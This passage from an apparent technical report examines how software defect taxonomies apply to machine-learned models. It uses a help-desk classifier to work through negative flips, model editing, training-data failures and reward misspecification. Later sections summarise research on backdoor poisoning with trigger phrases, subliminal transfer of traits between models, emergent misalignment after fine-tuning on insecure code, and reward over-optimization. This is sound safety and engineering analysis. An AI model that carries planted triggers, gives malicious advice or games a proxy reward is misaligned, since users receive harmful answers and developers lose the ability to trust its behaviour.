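| Edited weights | Overwrites some of the stored numbers so that the model answers "urgent" | Assignment, incorrect |
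| Output filter | Adds a rule that checks every "routine" message for words such as "smoke" | Checking, missing |
| New prompt | Adds a sentence about smoke to the text that the program passes to the model | Interface, incorrect |
| Rollback | Restores the previous version, which sorted the message correctly | Build/package/merge, incorrect |
| Withdrawal from this use | Changes the staff handbook so that people phone in safety reports | Documentation, missing |

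Some of these entries are debatable. ODC has no type for training data, and "function" fits only if we say the model lacked a capability. Someone else might classify a prompt as documentation. But nobody could reasonably put all seven remedies under one type, even though the failure is the same in every row.

ODC uses defect types to direct attention to a stage of development, so a manager would draw different conclusions about the same failure depending on which fix the team happened to choose.

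Chillarege and colleagues classified defects by the fix rather than the programmer's opinion because the fix describes work just completed. When a team responds to a learned model's failure by adding a filter, the record of that fix is still accurate. But the team may have chosen a filter because of its budget, its deadline or its access to the model. A company that rents a model from a developer often can't change the model's objective or weights, so the company's records would mostly show checking, interface and documentation defects, whatever was wrong with the model.

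Teams also combine remedies. If the help desk adds a filter today and retrains next month, there are two defects under ODC, but probably only one if the filter works well enough that nobody retrains.

### Alternative fixes in ordinary code

A defender of ODC can reply that ordinary bugs have alternative fixes too. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012), a theoretical paper, finds no unambiguous technical definition of a program fault. It argues that "inferring a fault includes finding a remedy", because without a proposed remedy no one can check that they have found a fault.

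*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) gives the example of a program that should sum the list elements a[1] to a[N] but sums a[0] to a[N−1]. A programmer can fix it by running the loop counter from 1 to N, or by leaving the counter alone and adding a[i+1] instead of a[i] at each step. Making both changes breaks the program again, because the sum then runs from a[2] to a[N+1]. Diallo and colleagues count two faults in the original program, although one repair is enough to correct it.

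The reply is correct but incomplete. Even in a program of a few lines, a fix doesn't determine a unique defect type, since one programmer might record the first change as an assignment defect and another might record the second as an algorithm defect. Learned models differ from such programs in degree, in two ways.

The first difference is how widely the remedies are spread. Both corrections to the sum are in the same loop, and one person could make either in a minute. The seven remedies for the smoke message require changes to the data, the training code, the weights, the surrounding program or the staff handbook, which may belong to different departments or companies.

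The two corrected programs give the same sum for every list, so a user cannot tell which fix the programmer chose. The help desk's remedies all give the same result for the smoke message, but they have different effects on other messages. The filter sends an invitation to a smoke-free barbecue to the urgent queue, the changed objective raises more false alarms about every subject, and the rollback brings back the previous version's mistakes. To judge whether one of these changes corrected a fault, the help desk has to examine its effect on all the other messages.

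### Relative correctness

Diallo and colleagues use a definition of a fault that takes the other inputs into account. They call the set of inputs that a program handles correctly its competence domain. For a program p, this is

C(p) = {x : the result of p on x meets the requirement}

A program p′ is more correct than p if C(p′) contains all of C(p), and strictly more correct if it also contains at least one further input. A fault is any part of a program whose replacement could make the program strictly more correct. In the sum example, the faulty program gives the right answer only when a[0] equals a[N]. Either correction also gives the right answer in all other cases.

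This definition suits learned models in one respect, because a change can count as a repair even if the result still makes mistakes. Diallo and colleagues demonstrate the advantage on ordinary code. They made three changes to a working program that expresses a number as the difference of two squares, then used a tool to generate 48 variants of the altered program, each with one arithmetic operator replaced. None of the variants was fully correct, so a search that accepted only correct programs would have ended there. Two were strictly more correct than the altered program on the test data. One did not lead to a correct program, but by repeating the procedure from the other, the researchers recovered the original program in three steps.

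For a learned model, the replaceable part can be the whole weights file. Retraining removes a fault if the new model correctly sorts every message that the old one sorted correctly, plus at least one more. This test requires a right answer for each message. If the help desk has specified only an overall accuracy rate, the models have no competence domains (the sets of messages they sort correctly) to compare.

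Relative correctness identifies fixes that do no harm, but it can't distinguish a general repair from a memorised answer. Suppose the help desk adds a rule that applies only to the exact text "there is a smell of smoke in the server room". The rule corrects one message and breaks none, so the system becomes strictly more correct, and the part that lacked the rule counts as a fault. But a message that reads "I can smell smoke near the servers" may still go to the routine queue.

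### Negative flips

Retraining has the opposite problem, because it can correct many messages at once but rarely leaves all the others alone. Suppose the help desk retrains its model and compares the two versions on 10,000 messages. Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent, with these invented results:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
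| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The 300 messages that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases:

300 / 10,000 = 3 percent

Some researchers divide by the 9,000 cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3 percent, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

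The new model is more accurate than the old one, but it is not more correct in Diallo and colleagues' sense, because it gets 300 messages wrong that the old one got right. This retraining therefore removed no fault. The old weights may still have been faulty, since a different set of weights might correct the 500 messages without breaking the 300. Even finding no negative flips among 9,000 messages would not prove that a new model was more correct, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,000.

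The negative flip rate comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers. The study compared two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one model with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2 percent with no gain in accuracy.

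This result complicates any attempt to infer a defect from its fix. Suppose the help desk adds 300 safety reports and retrains, and the model now sorts the smoke message correctly. The new data may be the reason, but retraining on the old data with another random seed might have done the same. To find out, the help desk would have to compare repeated training runs with and without the new data, much as Jahangirova and colleagues did when they checked recorded fixes. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) also measures the negative flip rate of models retrained on more data, but that rate alone doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the seed.

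Yan and colleagues also compared the rate with what chance would produce. If the help desk's two models made mistakes independently, the rate would be 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2 percent. The actual rate is 3 percent, about 42 percent of that, so the models share many of their strengths but far from all.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training for it. Yan and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the new model for matching the old one's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. In one experiment on ImageNet, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. Just giving more weight to the examples the old model had classified correctly reduced the negative flip rate much less on ImageNet and raised it on a second collection.

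Updating a language model can also break answers that were correct. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8 percent. In another test, one model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu always took each model's most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

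They also tried to predict which answers an update would break. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update, and the broken answers were not simply those on which the old model had been least confident, so a team can't easily predict which of its messages to retest.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied models that grade how well a text answers a search query, keeping the prompts fixed and replacing only the model. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, exact agreement with human graders rose from 46.8 to 54.1 percent on one set of queries and from 58.8 to 62.0 percent on another, but the rate at which correct grades became wrong was 5.7 percent.

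The same update can improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another. Yu and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for a grade directly and another that has the model check the text against a list of questions. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement on the first set of queries fell from 55.8 to 35.6 percent with the direct prompt and rose from 39.0 to 45.1 percent with the list. A team using the direct prompt could restore the old model or rewrite the prompt. ODC would record a build defect in the first case and an interface defect in the second, even though the failure comes from the combination of the new model and the direct prompt.

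### Editing the weights directly

Editing the weights is the remedy most like a code patch, because it is meant to change one answer and leave the rest alone. Early tests of ROME and similar methods reported success rates of about 96 percent. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated such tests under more realistic conditions. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answer, and asked again. Across six methods, the average success rate for one Llama 2 model was 38.5 percent.

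Most of the gap came from how earlier researchers scored answers. They gave the model the correct beginning of the answer while it produced the rest, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. For example, one edited model produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the correct answer was "April 1st". The older scoring would have discarded everything after the date and counted the answer as right.

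A single edit had only minor side effects in these tests. But when Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10 percent, and the edited models preserved only about 21 percent of their answers to unrelated questions. Later edits also overwrote earlier ones.

Newer methods perform much better. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that researchers had dismissed ordinary further training because they applied it badly, training on each new fact until the model had memorised it before starting on the next. The paper's method instead goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly in small batches and changes only a small part of the model. In testing, the model wrote its answers freely, as in realistic use. After 100,000 edits, a model with 72 billion weights gave the new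 answer to 99.8 percent of the edited questions, and its average score on general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5 percent.

On reworded questions, however, the success rate was 57.6 percent. A comparable result for the help desk would mean that the model handles the original smoke message almost perfectly but misses about four in ten reports that describe the same danger in other words. Yang, Tang and colleagues expect training on several wordings of each fact to help, and it did in a smaller test.

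*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports good results after as many as 500,000 edits with a method that rescales each update using running statistics from earlier ones. Its scores may not be comparable with those of Yang, Tang and colleagues. Both groups tested an older method, UltraEdit, on the same Llama 3 model and collection of questions. Ma and colleagues found that it succeeded on 90 percent of 20,000 edits, whereas Yang, Tang and colleagues found 35 percent success after 3,000. More edits should make the task harder, so the difference probably comes mostly from how strictly each group scored the answers.

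A correct answer after an edit can also be shallow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English, then asked them to complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models still tended to answer "English". With MEMIT, a widely used editing method, a Llama 3 model gave the new answer to 98 percent of ordinary prompts in one collection and to 69 percent of the negated ones. The effect varied widely, and in another collection the model gave the new answer to only 6 percent of negated prompts.

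Their other test, which asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false, gave more consistent results. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT produced the new answer 93 percent of the time but judged the corresponding statement correctly only 37 percent of the time. In that case, the edit had mostly taught the model to produce a word after a name.

Some side effects don't show up in ordinary accuracy tests. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) describes a model whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was unchanged after 1,000 edits. But it had become much worse at deciding when to trust a document that contradicted what it had learned, even about facts that nobody had edited. Whether other abilities suffer depends on the editing method. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports stable results on six general tasks with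 its own method, while two older methods noticeably reduced performance in programming and science.

One remedy can also undo another. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that further training on unrelated data generally weakened earlier edits, though in one case the success rate of 1,000 edits rose by 3.4 percentage points. A team that edits the smoke message, closes the record and later trains the model for another purpose would have to test the message again.

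Even a clean edit is poor evidence about the original defect. Yang, Tang and colleagues tried every layer of three models and several parts within each layer, and nearly all of these locations could be edited to store the new facts. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed far from where causal tracing locates a fact. If the help desk records an assignment defect in layer 22, the entry describes where someone chose to make the edit.

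### Bad fixes at IBM

Fixes to ordinary software can be faulty too. When a customer reported a new fault, IBM opened an "authorized program analysis report" (APAR) to develop and distribute a correction. A faulty correction led to another report, known as a PE APAR. Chillarege describes these as "few and far between" but gives no rate, so they can't be compared numerically with negative flips. He attributes them mainly to IBM's inability to reproduce a customer's complicated environment in its laboratory. Developers of learned models face the same difficulty, because their test messages never quite match the ones users will send.

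At IBM, a fix that broke something else was an exception and received its own report. Yan and colleagues, however, found that every pair of image classifiers they compared had negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one did not. This was true even of upgrades to much more accurate models. They note that companies update trained models only sporadically because even a better model can break software that depends on its outputs. Rolling back the update is a natural response to serious damage, and OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-4o in 2025. But a rollback also loses the cases the update had corrected.

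ODC has no settled way to count the 300 help desk messages that the fix broke. They could be 300 defects, one defect or none, because Chillarege's definition depends on whether a further change is necessary. If the help desk is satisfied with 92 percent, it will require no further change, and its records will list the smoke message as fixed but have no entry for the 300.

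## Failures that come from training data

The help desk's first model misrouted the smoke report even though its code was sound and its weights followed from the data. An investigator would probably blame the training messages, because none reported a fire and the only two that mentioned smoke were correctly labelled messages about a barbecue.

A data failure is one traced to what the training data contain, lack or misstate. There are four kinds, which differ in what an inspector would find in the data.

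### Four kinds of data failure

*Wrong records* misstate something. Software that digitised two biology papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, producing "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, count 22 papers that contain it. When they gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

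Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training sets and identified CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages, as the most likely source. Their evidence is circumstantial because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Retraction Watch (2025) had earlier reported the column explanation as one investigator's speculation. The test is also lenient on the models, because a model that completes a badly scanned paper with the phrase may be recalling its training text accurately. The phrase would do more harm in an answer to a question about microscopes than in such a completion.

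*Missing coverage* means the training data contain too few examples of a kind of input the model will receive in use. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' error rates were as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 percent of one face dataset that researchers commonly used and about 86 percent of another. The companies had not published their training data, so a shortage of darker-skinned faces is a plausible but unproven cause.

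Data can also contain *true but misleading correlations*. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) discusses records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, among whom those with asthma died less often than the others. The records were accurate, but hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively, which saved many of them. A model trained on the records learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Using it to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthma patients.

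*Planted records* are training data that someone adds to make the model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. For those models, the planted text was 0.00016 percent of the total. If all documents were equally long, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing a planted one.

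Of the failures that come from training data, the classic schemes best handle those caused by records an attacker planted. The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues has values for malicious and deliberate faults, and the phrase the attacker uses to set off the failure is a trigger in the strict sense, a condition that activates a hidden fault.

### Label errors in standard test sets

Wrong records are the best-studied kind, mostly because researchers have checked the labels in well-known test sets. A model doesn't learn from test data, so a wrong label there makes the test oracle unreliable without causing a data failure. But the people who build a test set often label the training set in the same way. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with hand-marked objects. The corrected annotations contained 8.0 percent more objects in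 the training part and 9.2 percent more in the validation part.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten popular test sets. They used an algorithm to flag labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item selected for checking. On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of all labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, with estimates ranging from 0.15 percent for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12 percent for QuickDraw (quick sketches).

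Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 wrong labels among the 50,000 validation images (5.8 percent) in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of about 12 percent. Northcutt and colleagues had people check only 5,440 flagged images, whereas Volkov's team used trained annotators to check the whole set. The team had expected to write the guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising the class definitions as the work went on. One recurring question was whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

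Judgments that a label is wrong are therefore less repeatable than the percentages suggest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same images. By Guo's rules, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong according to one and 15.7 percent according to the other, and the two agreed on whether the original label was wrong for 86 percent of the images. They would agree on about 77 percent by chance, so kappa is only about 0.4. Two teams that each filed a defect report for every wrong ImageNet label would file rather different sets of reports.

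Guo also examined the 1,892 images that all 66 of his main classifiers got wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61 percent had a wrong label. Only 11 percent were clear model failures, where the image had one labelled object and a correct label that no classifier predicted. An engineer who records a strong model's wrong outputs as failures may therefore be recording labelling errors.

Newer test sets have the same problem. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that about 37 percent of the tasks in BIRD and 27 percent of those in Spider, two test sets for turning questions into database queries, contain annotation errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that builders of new benchmarks often copy items from old ones without correcting the errors. IEEE's scheme covers this case with "referred", a sample disposition for a defect in another organisation's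 asset that goes back to that organisation for correction.

A wrong label in training data does not necessarily cause a failure. Northcutt and colleagues cite several studies concluding that neural networks tolerate a good deal of label noise. Under IEEE's distinction between defects and faults, a mislabelled message is a defect if the help desk requires correct labels, but it becomes a fault only if it leads to a failure.

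### What "data" means in the classic schemes

Several existing schemes have a category called "data", but it rarely covers problems in training data, such as a mislabelled message.

| Scheme | What "data" covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Definition, initialisation, mapping, access or use of data in a model, specification or program | A variable without an initial value |
| Islam and colleagues | Input that is badly formatted or not cleaned before it reaches the model | A list where the program expects a number |
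| AIODC | Problems with training or test data; in its trial, only a wrong shape and a missing processing step | A wrong tensor shape |

The worked examples in IEEE's 2009 standard include two defects of the type "data". One is black text that should have been blue, and the other is a requirements document that gives amounts in thousands of dollars instead of millions. Neither involves training data. IEEE's closest sample case to a training data defect is a "missing or incorrect value in pick list", where a pick list is a menu of permitted values.

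If a company added up the "data" defects of an accounting program and a learned model, it would count uninitialised variables together with mislabelled e-mails. These have different causes, and different people would have to prevent them. The company could separate them by adding a defect type for training records, since IEEE lets each organisation choose its own values.

### Wrong, missing or extra

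IEEE's "mode" attribute fits training data better than its "type" attribute because it describes how a work product differs from what it should be, without referring to code. The value "wrong" also covers anything inconsistent or ambiguous, and "extra" covers anything unnecessary.

| Problem in the training data | Mode | What the classifier must know |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent message labelled "routine" | Wrong | The right label |
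| Too few messages in Polish | Missing | Which messages the model will receive |
| A planted document | Extra | That somebody planted it |
| Asthma patients who survived because of treatment | Unclear | How hospitals chose the treatment |

Mode also distinguishes between problems in ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the validation images show objects from several classes but have only one label each, so labels are missing. Another 3.8 percent contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes, and one could reasonably call those images extra.

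The pneumonia records are hard to classify because none of them is wrong or superfluous. It is more sensible to say that the data lack a field recording how each patient was treated than that they lack asthma patients who received ordinary treatment, because a hospital could supply such patients only by withholding care.

A smaller difficulty with the barbecue messages is that the mode depends on the remedy. An engineer might add reports of real fires and record "missing", or delete the two barbecue messages and record "extra", though both entries describe the same shortage of evidence about smoke. Adding reports is the better remedy, since deleting the barbecue messages would leave the model with no evidence about the word "smoke". Mode is therefore reliable for a single record with an agreed right answer, but less reliable for a whole collection.

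### Tracing an output to training records

The help desk's first model is small enough for someone to search its training messages for the word "smoke". For larger models, researchers use training data attribution, which estimates how much each training record contributed to an output. The direct method is to remove a record, train again and see how the output changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 messages takes 10,000 training runs, and more to average out the effect of the random seed.

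An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n records. Giving one record slightly less weight moves that minimum a little, and calculus gives the direction and size of the move. For the removal of a record z, the predicted change in the loss on a test message t is

change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) · g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

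Here g(t) and g(z) list how the loss on each message changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the objective curves around the minimum. Its inverse converts a small push on the weights into the distance they move. If the result is negative, removing the record should improve the output.

Most of the computation comes from H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. The help desk's model has 5,001 weights, so H has about 25 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

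The estimates predict the effect of actually removing a record better for some models than for others. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the method to machine learning, found that the estimates closely matched retraining for a simple model like the help desk's. Large networks violate the method's assumptions because their training usually stops before reaching a minimum and could have ended at many different ones. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that for such networks the estimates often disagree with retraining. They more closely match the effect of removing a record while keeping the model's behaviour near what it is now.

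In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom showed in *MAGIC* that much better predictions are possible. Their method fixes the random seed and the order of the records, then calculates how a small change in the data would have carried through every step of training. In tests on fairly small models, its predictions nearly matched the results of actual retraining. But it needs an exactly repeatable training run and a new calculation for each output investigated, so it is impractical for most failures of a large commercial model. Snoswell and colleagues had neither the weights nor the full training data of the commercial models they tested, so they compared the answers of older and newer models.

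Even a perfect influence score would not identify a defect. The two barbecue messages would score highly for the smoke message, but both are labeled correctly. As with weights, someone has to compare the influential records with a requirement.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In some cases, reading the influential records would not help, because none of them has a visible flaw. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the best-known example in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) lists a version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

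1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

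The student often names the teacher's preferred animal, but how often depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. When they adjusted all the student's weights, it named the cat 3 percent of the time. When they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, it did so 87 percent of the time with the smallest addition. They report each method at the learning rate (the step size) that produced the strongest preference, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to typical results.

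LoRA isn't necessary for the effect, because training all the weights on 500,000 lists also passed on the preference strongly. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, because it was weak for very small and very large additions and absent when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues traced the weakness for small additions to the use of one learning rate for all sizes.

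Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on a trigger. In one setting, a student trained with a standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the test included that instruction and 12.9 percent when it didn't, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex statement about AI being superior to humans. Feng and colleagues cite later work reporting that capabilities and backdoors transfer, so the effect may be broader than it first seemed.

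Whether the lists are a defective work product depends on the requirement. They satisfy requirements that the numbers be correctly formatted and that animals not be mentioned. They violate a requirement that training leave the student's preferences unchanged, but only with some training methods, so the result for the same 25,800 lists can differ between companies. Classifying this as a fault in the training pipeline is therefore more accurate than classifying it as a fault in the data alone. Influence scores have the same limitation, since each describes a record's effect within one training setup.

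A requirement about origin is easier to check. The help desk could refuse training data from any model with instructions or traits that should not be passed on, and the lists would then be defective regardless of their use. But the rule must also cover models that influence training without writing the text. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that scores existing pairs of answers by how far the instruction to love owls shifts a model towards the preferred answer, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Students trained on these pairs also acquired the preference for owls. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own text while a misbehaving teacher supplied only the probability of each word or word fragment. The students still acquired the misbehaviour, and more strongly than when they trained on text the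 teacher had written.

A useful record would name every model that wrote, selected or scored the data. Data inspection alone is a poor substitute. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that the available preventive methods mostly depend on knowing which trait is being transferred.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a failure called emergent misalignment. Someone inspecting the training data would find something wrong with it but would probably underestimate the consequences.

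Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this and found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Matching sets of good advice had no such effect. Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code answers were bad. With 5 percent bad answers, the model scored zero for misalignment, although an internal feature that they associate with toxic characters had already become more active. Each bad answer was the same defect at every proportion, but it contributed to a measurable failure only when enough of the other answers were also bad.

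The size of the effect also depends on more than how bad the answers are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal states before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but that differences in answer length, a misleading correlation in the researchers' own training data, explained most of this.

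In the most useful experiment for deciding what was defective, the original researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give an educational reason for wanting it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on this version wrote insecure code about as often as before but did not become broadly misaligned. The code can't be the whole cause of the misalignment, because it was in both datasets. The harmful dataset combined the code with requests that gave no reason for it.

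Whether the two datasets are defective depends on the requirement. If answers must contain secure code, both are defective, and IEEE's mode would be "wrong" for every record. If the model must not become malicious, only the version without the educational reason is defective. A company that wanted examples of insecure code to train a security scanner might find that both met its specification. IEEE defines a defect's severity as the greatest harm it could or did cause. An inspector who read one of these answers would reasonably enter the harm that one insecure program can do, because nothing in the answer suggests that a model trained on the dataset might recommend bank robbery. The severity would have to come from testing the trained model on unrelated questions.

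Such tests can also make a repair look more complete than it is. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. But *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises work on three remedies, including later training on good data. All three improved results on standard tests but could leave misbehaviour that returned in certain contexts. For one remedy, researchers tried to prevent the problem by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaving it out afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that a system prompt telling such a model that it writes insecure code could bring the misalignment back. A team that closed its defect record after the standard tests would have changed the fault's trigger without removing the fault.

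## Failures that come from the training objective

Suppose the help desk corrects every wrong label and adds many reports of real fires. Its next model could still fail if the training objective rewards something other than what the staff want. A failure traced to this difference is called an objective failure. The training succeeds, because the weights score well on the target the developer set.

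According to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), misspecification occurs when the specification a designer actually builds into a system differs from the one they had in mind. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified if the behaviour it leads to does not meet the user's expectations. This definition covers more cases, including one in which a user is confused about what some buttons do, so no reward that the user would accept as correct can lead to the outcome they want. Neither definition should include goal misgeneralization, in which the reward was right but the model learned to pursue something else that earned it during training.

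### Four kinds of objective failure

A coding mistake can make a program reward the opposite of what its developers chose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes such a case in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty term, and the text stayed fluent. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

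This was an ordinary bug with dramatic results. Under ODC, it would be an assignment defect, or an algorithm defect if the programmer thinks of the sign as part of a formula. IEEE lists an incorrect operator in an expression as an example of a logic defect. The insertion activity, the stage at which someone introduced the defect, is coding.

A *wrong choice of loss* means the code correctly calculates an unsuitable formula. Humbatova and colleagues distinguish this from a wrongly calculated loss. One of their interviewees described needing a more balanced loss than one that predicts a single class well and "screws up the other ones". The help desk's objective, the average of −log p, weights a missed urgent message and a false alarm equally. If a missed message is ten times as bad, the developer can multiply the loss on urgent messages by ten. This adds roughly log 10, or 2.3, to the constant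 b. The sum for the smoke message then rises from −1.2 to 1.1, and its probability of being urgent rises from 0.23 to 0.75.

When a model misroutes a report of smoke sent to a help desk, the error can count as a data failure or an objective failure, depending on whether the investigator thinks the help desk should have collected more such reports or accepted more false alarms. If the developer changes the loss function, the code at least shows which loss was replaced. Jahangirova and colleagues identify fault types from such differences between faulty and corrected programs.

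A *flawed proxy* is a measure that stands in for something nobody can write as a formula. In the same 2019 project, researchers trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, basing the reward on people's choices between summaries. They told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but said nothing about copying. The model trained on the most labels copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent for Reddit. Labellers preferred its news summaries to human-written ones in 84 percent of comparisons. However, they preferred the article's first three sentences to the model's summary in 60 percent.

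The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality they were meant to judge, perhaps because checking for copying is quick. The proxy still had some value, since the researchers counted 29 of 30 copied news summaries as accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) groups flawed proxies by how they differ from the true goal. Suppose the help desk's model also drafts replies. A reward that gives politeness too much weight relative to accuracy is misweighted, because it includes the right qualities in the wrong proportions. Rewarding a thumbs-up instead of a solved problem is an ontological misspecification, because it uses a different quality to capture the same idea. A reward that measures only English replies has the wrong scope. In some of the study's simulated tasks,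 the true reward dropped sharply once models became capable enough, so a proxy that works for one model may fail for a stronger one.

*Over-optimization* happens when a proxy is a good guide at first but becomes a bad one as training continues. It is the hardest of the four to record as a defect because the reward function stays the same throughout.

### When a higher score means a worse model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. Then they optimised a language model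 against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the optimised model π

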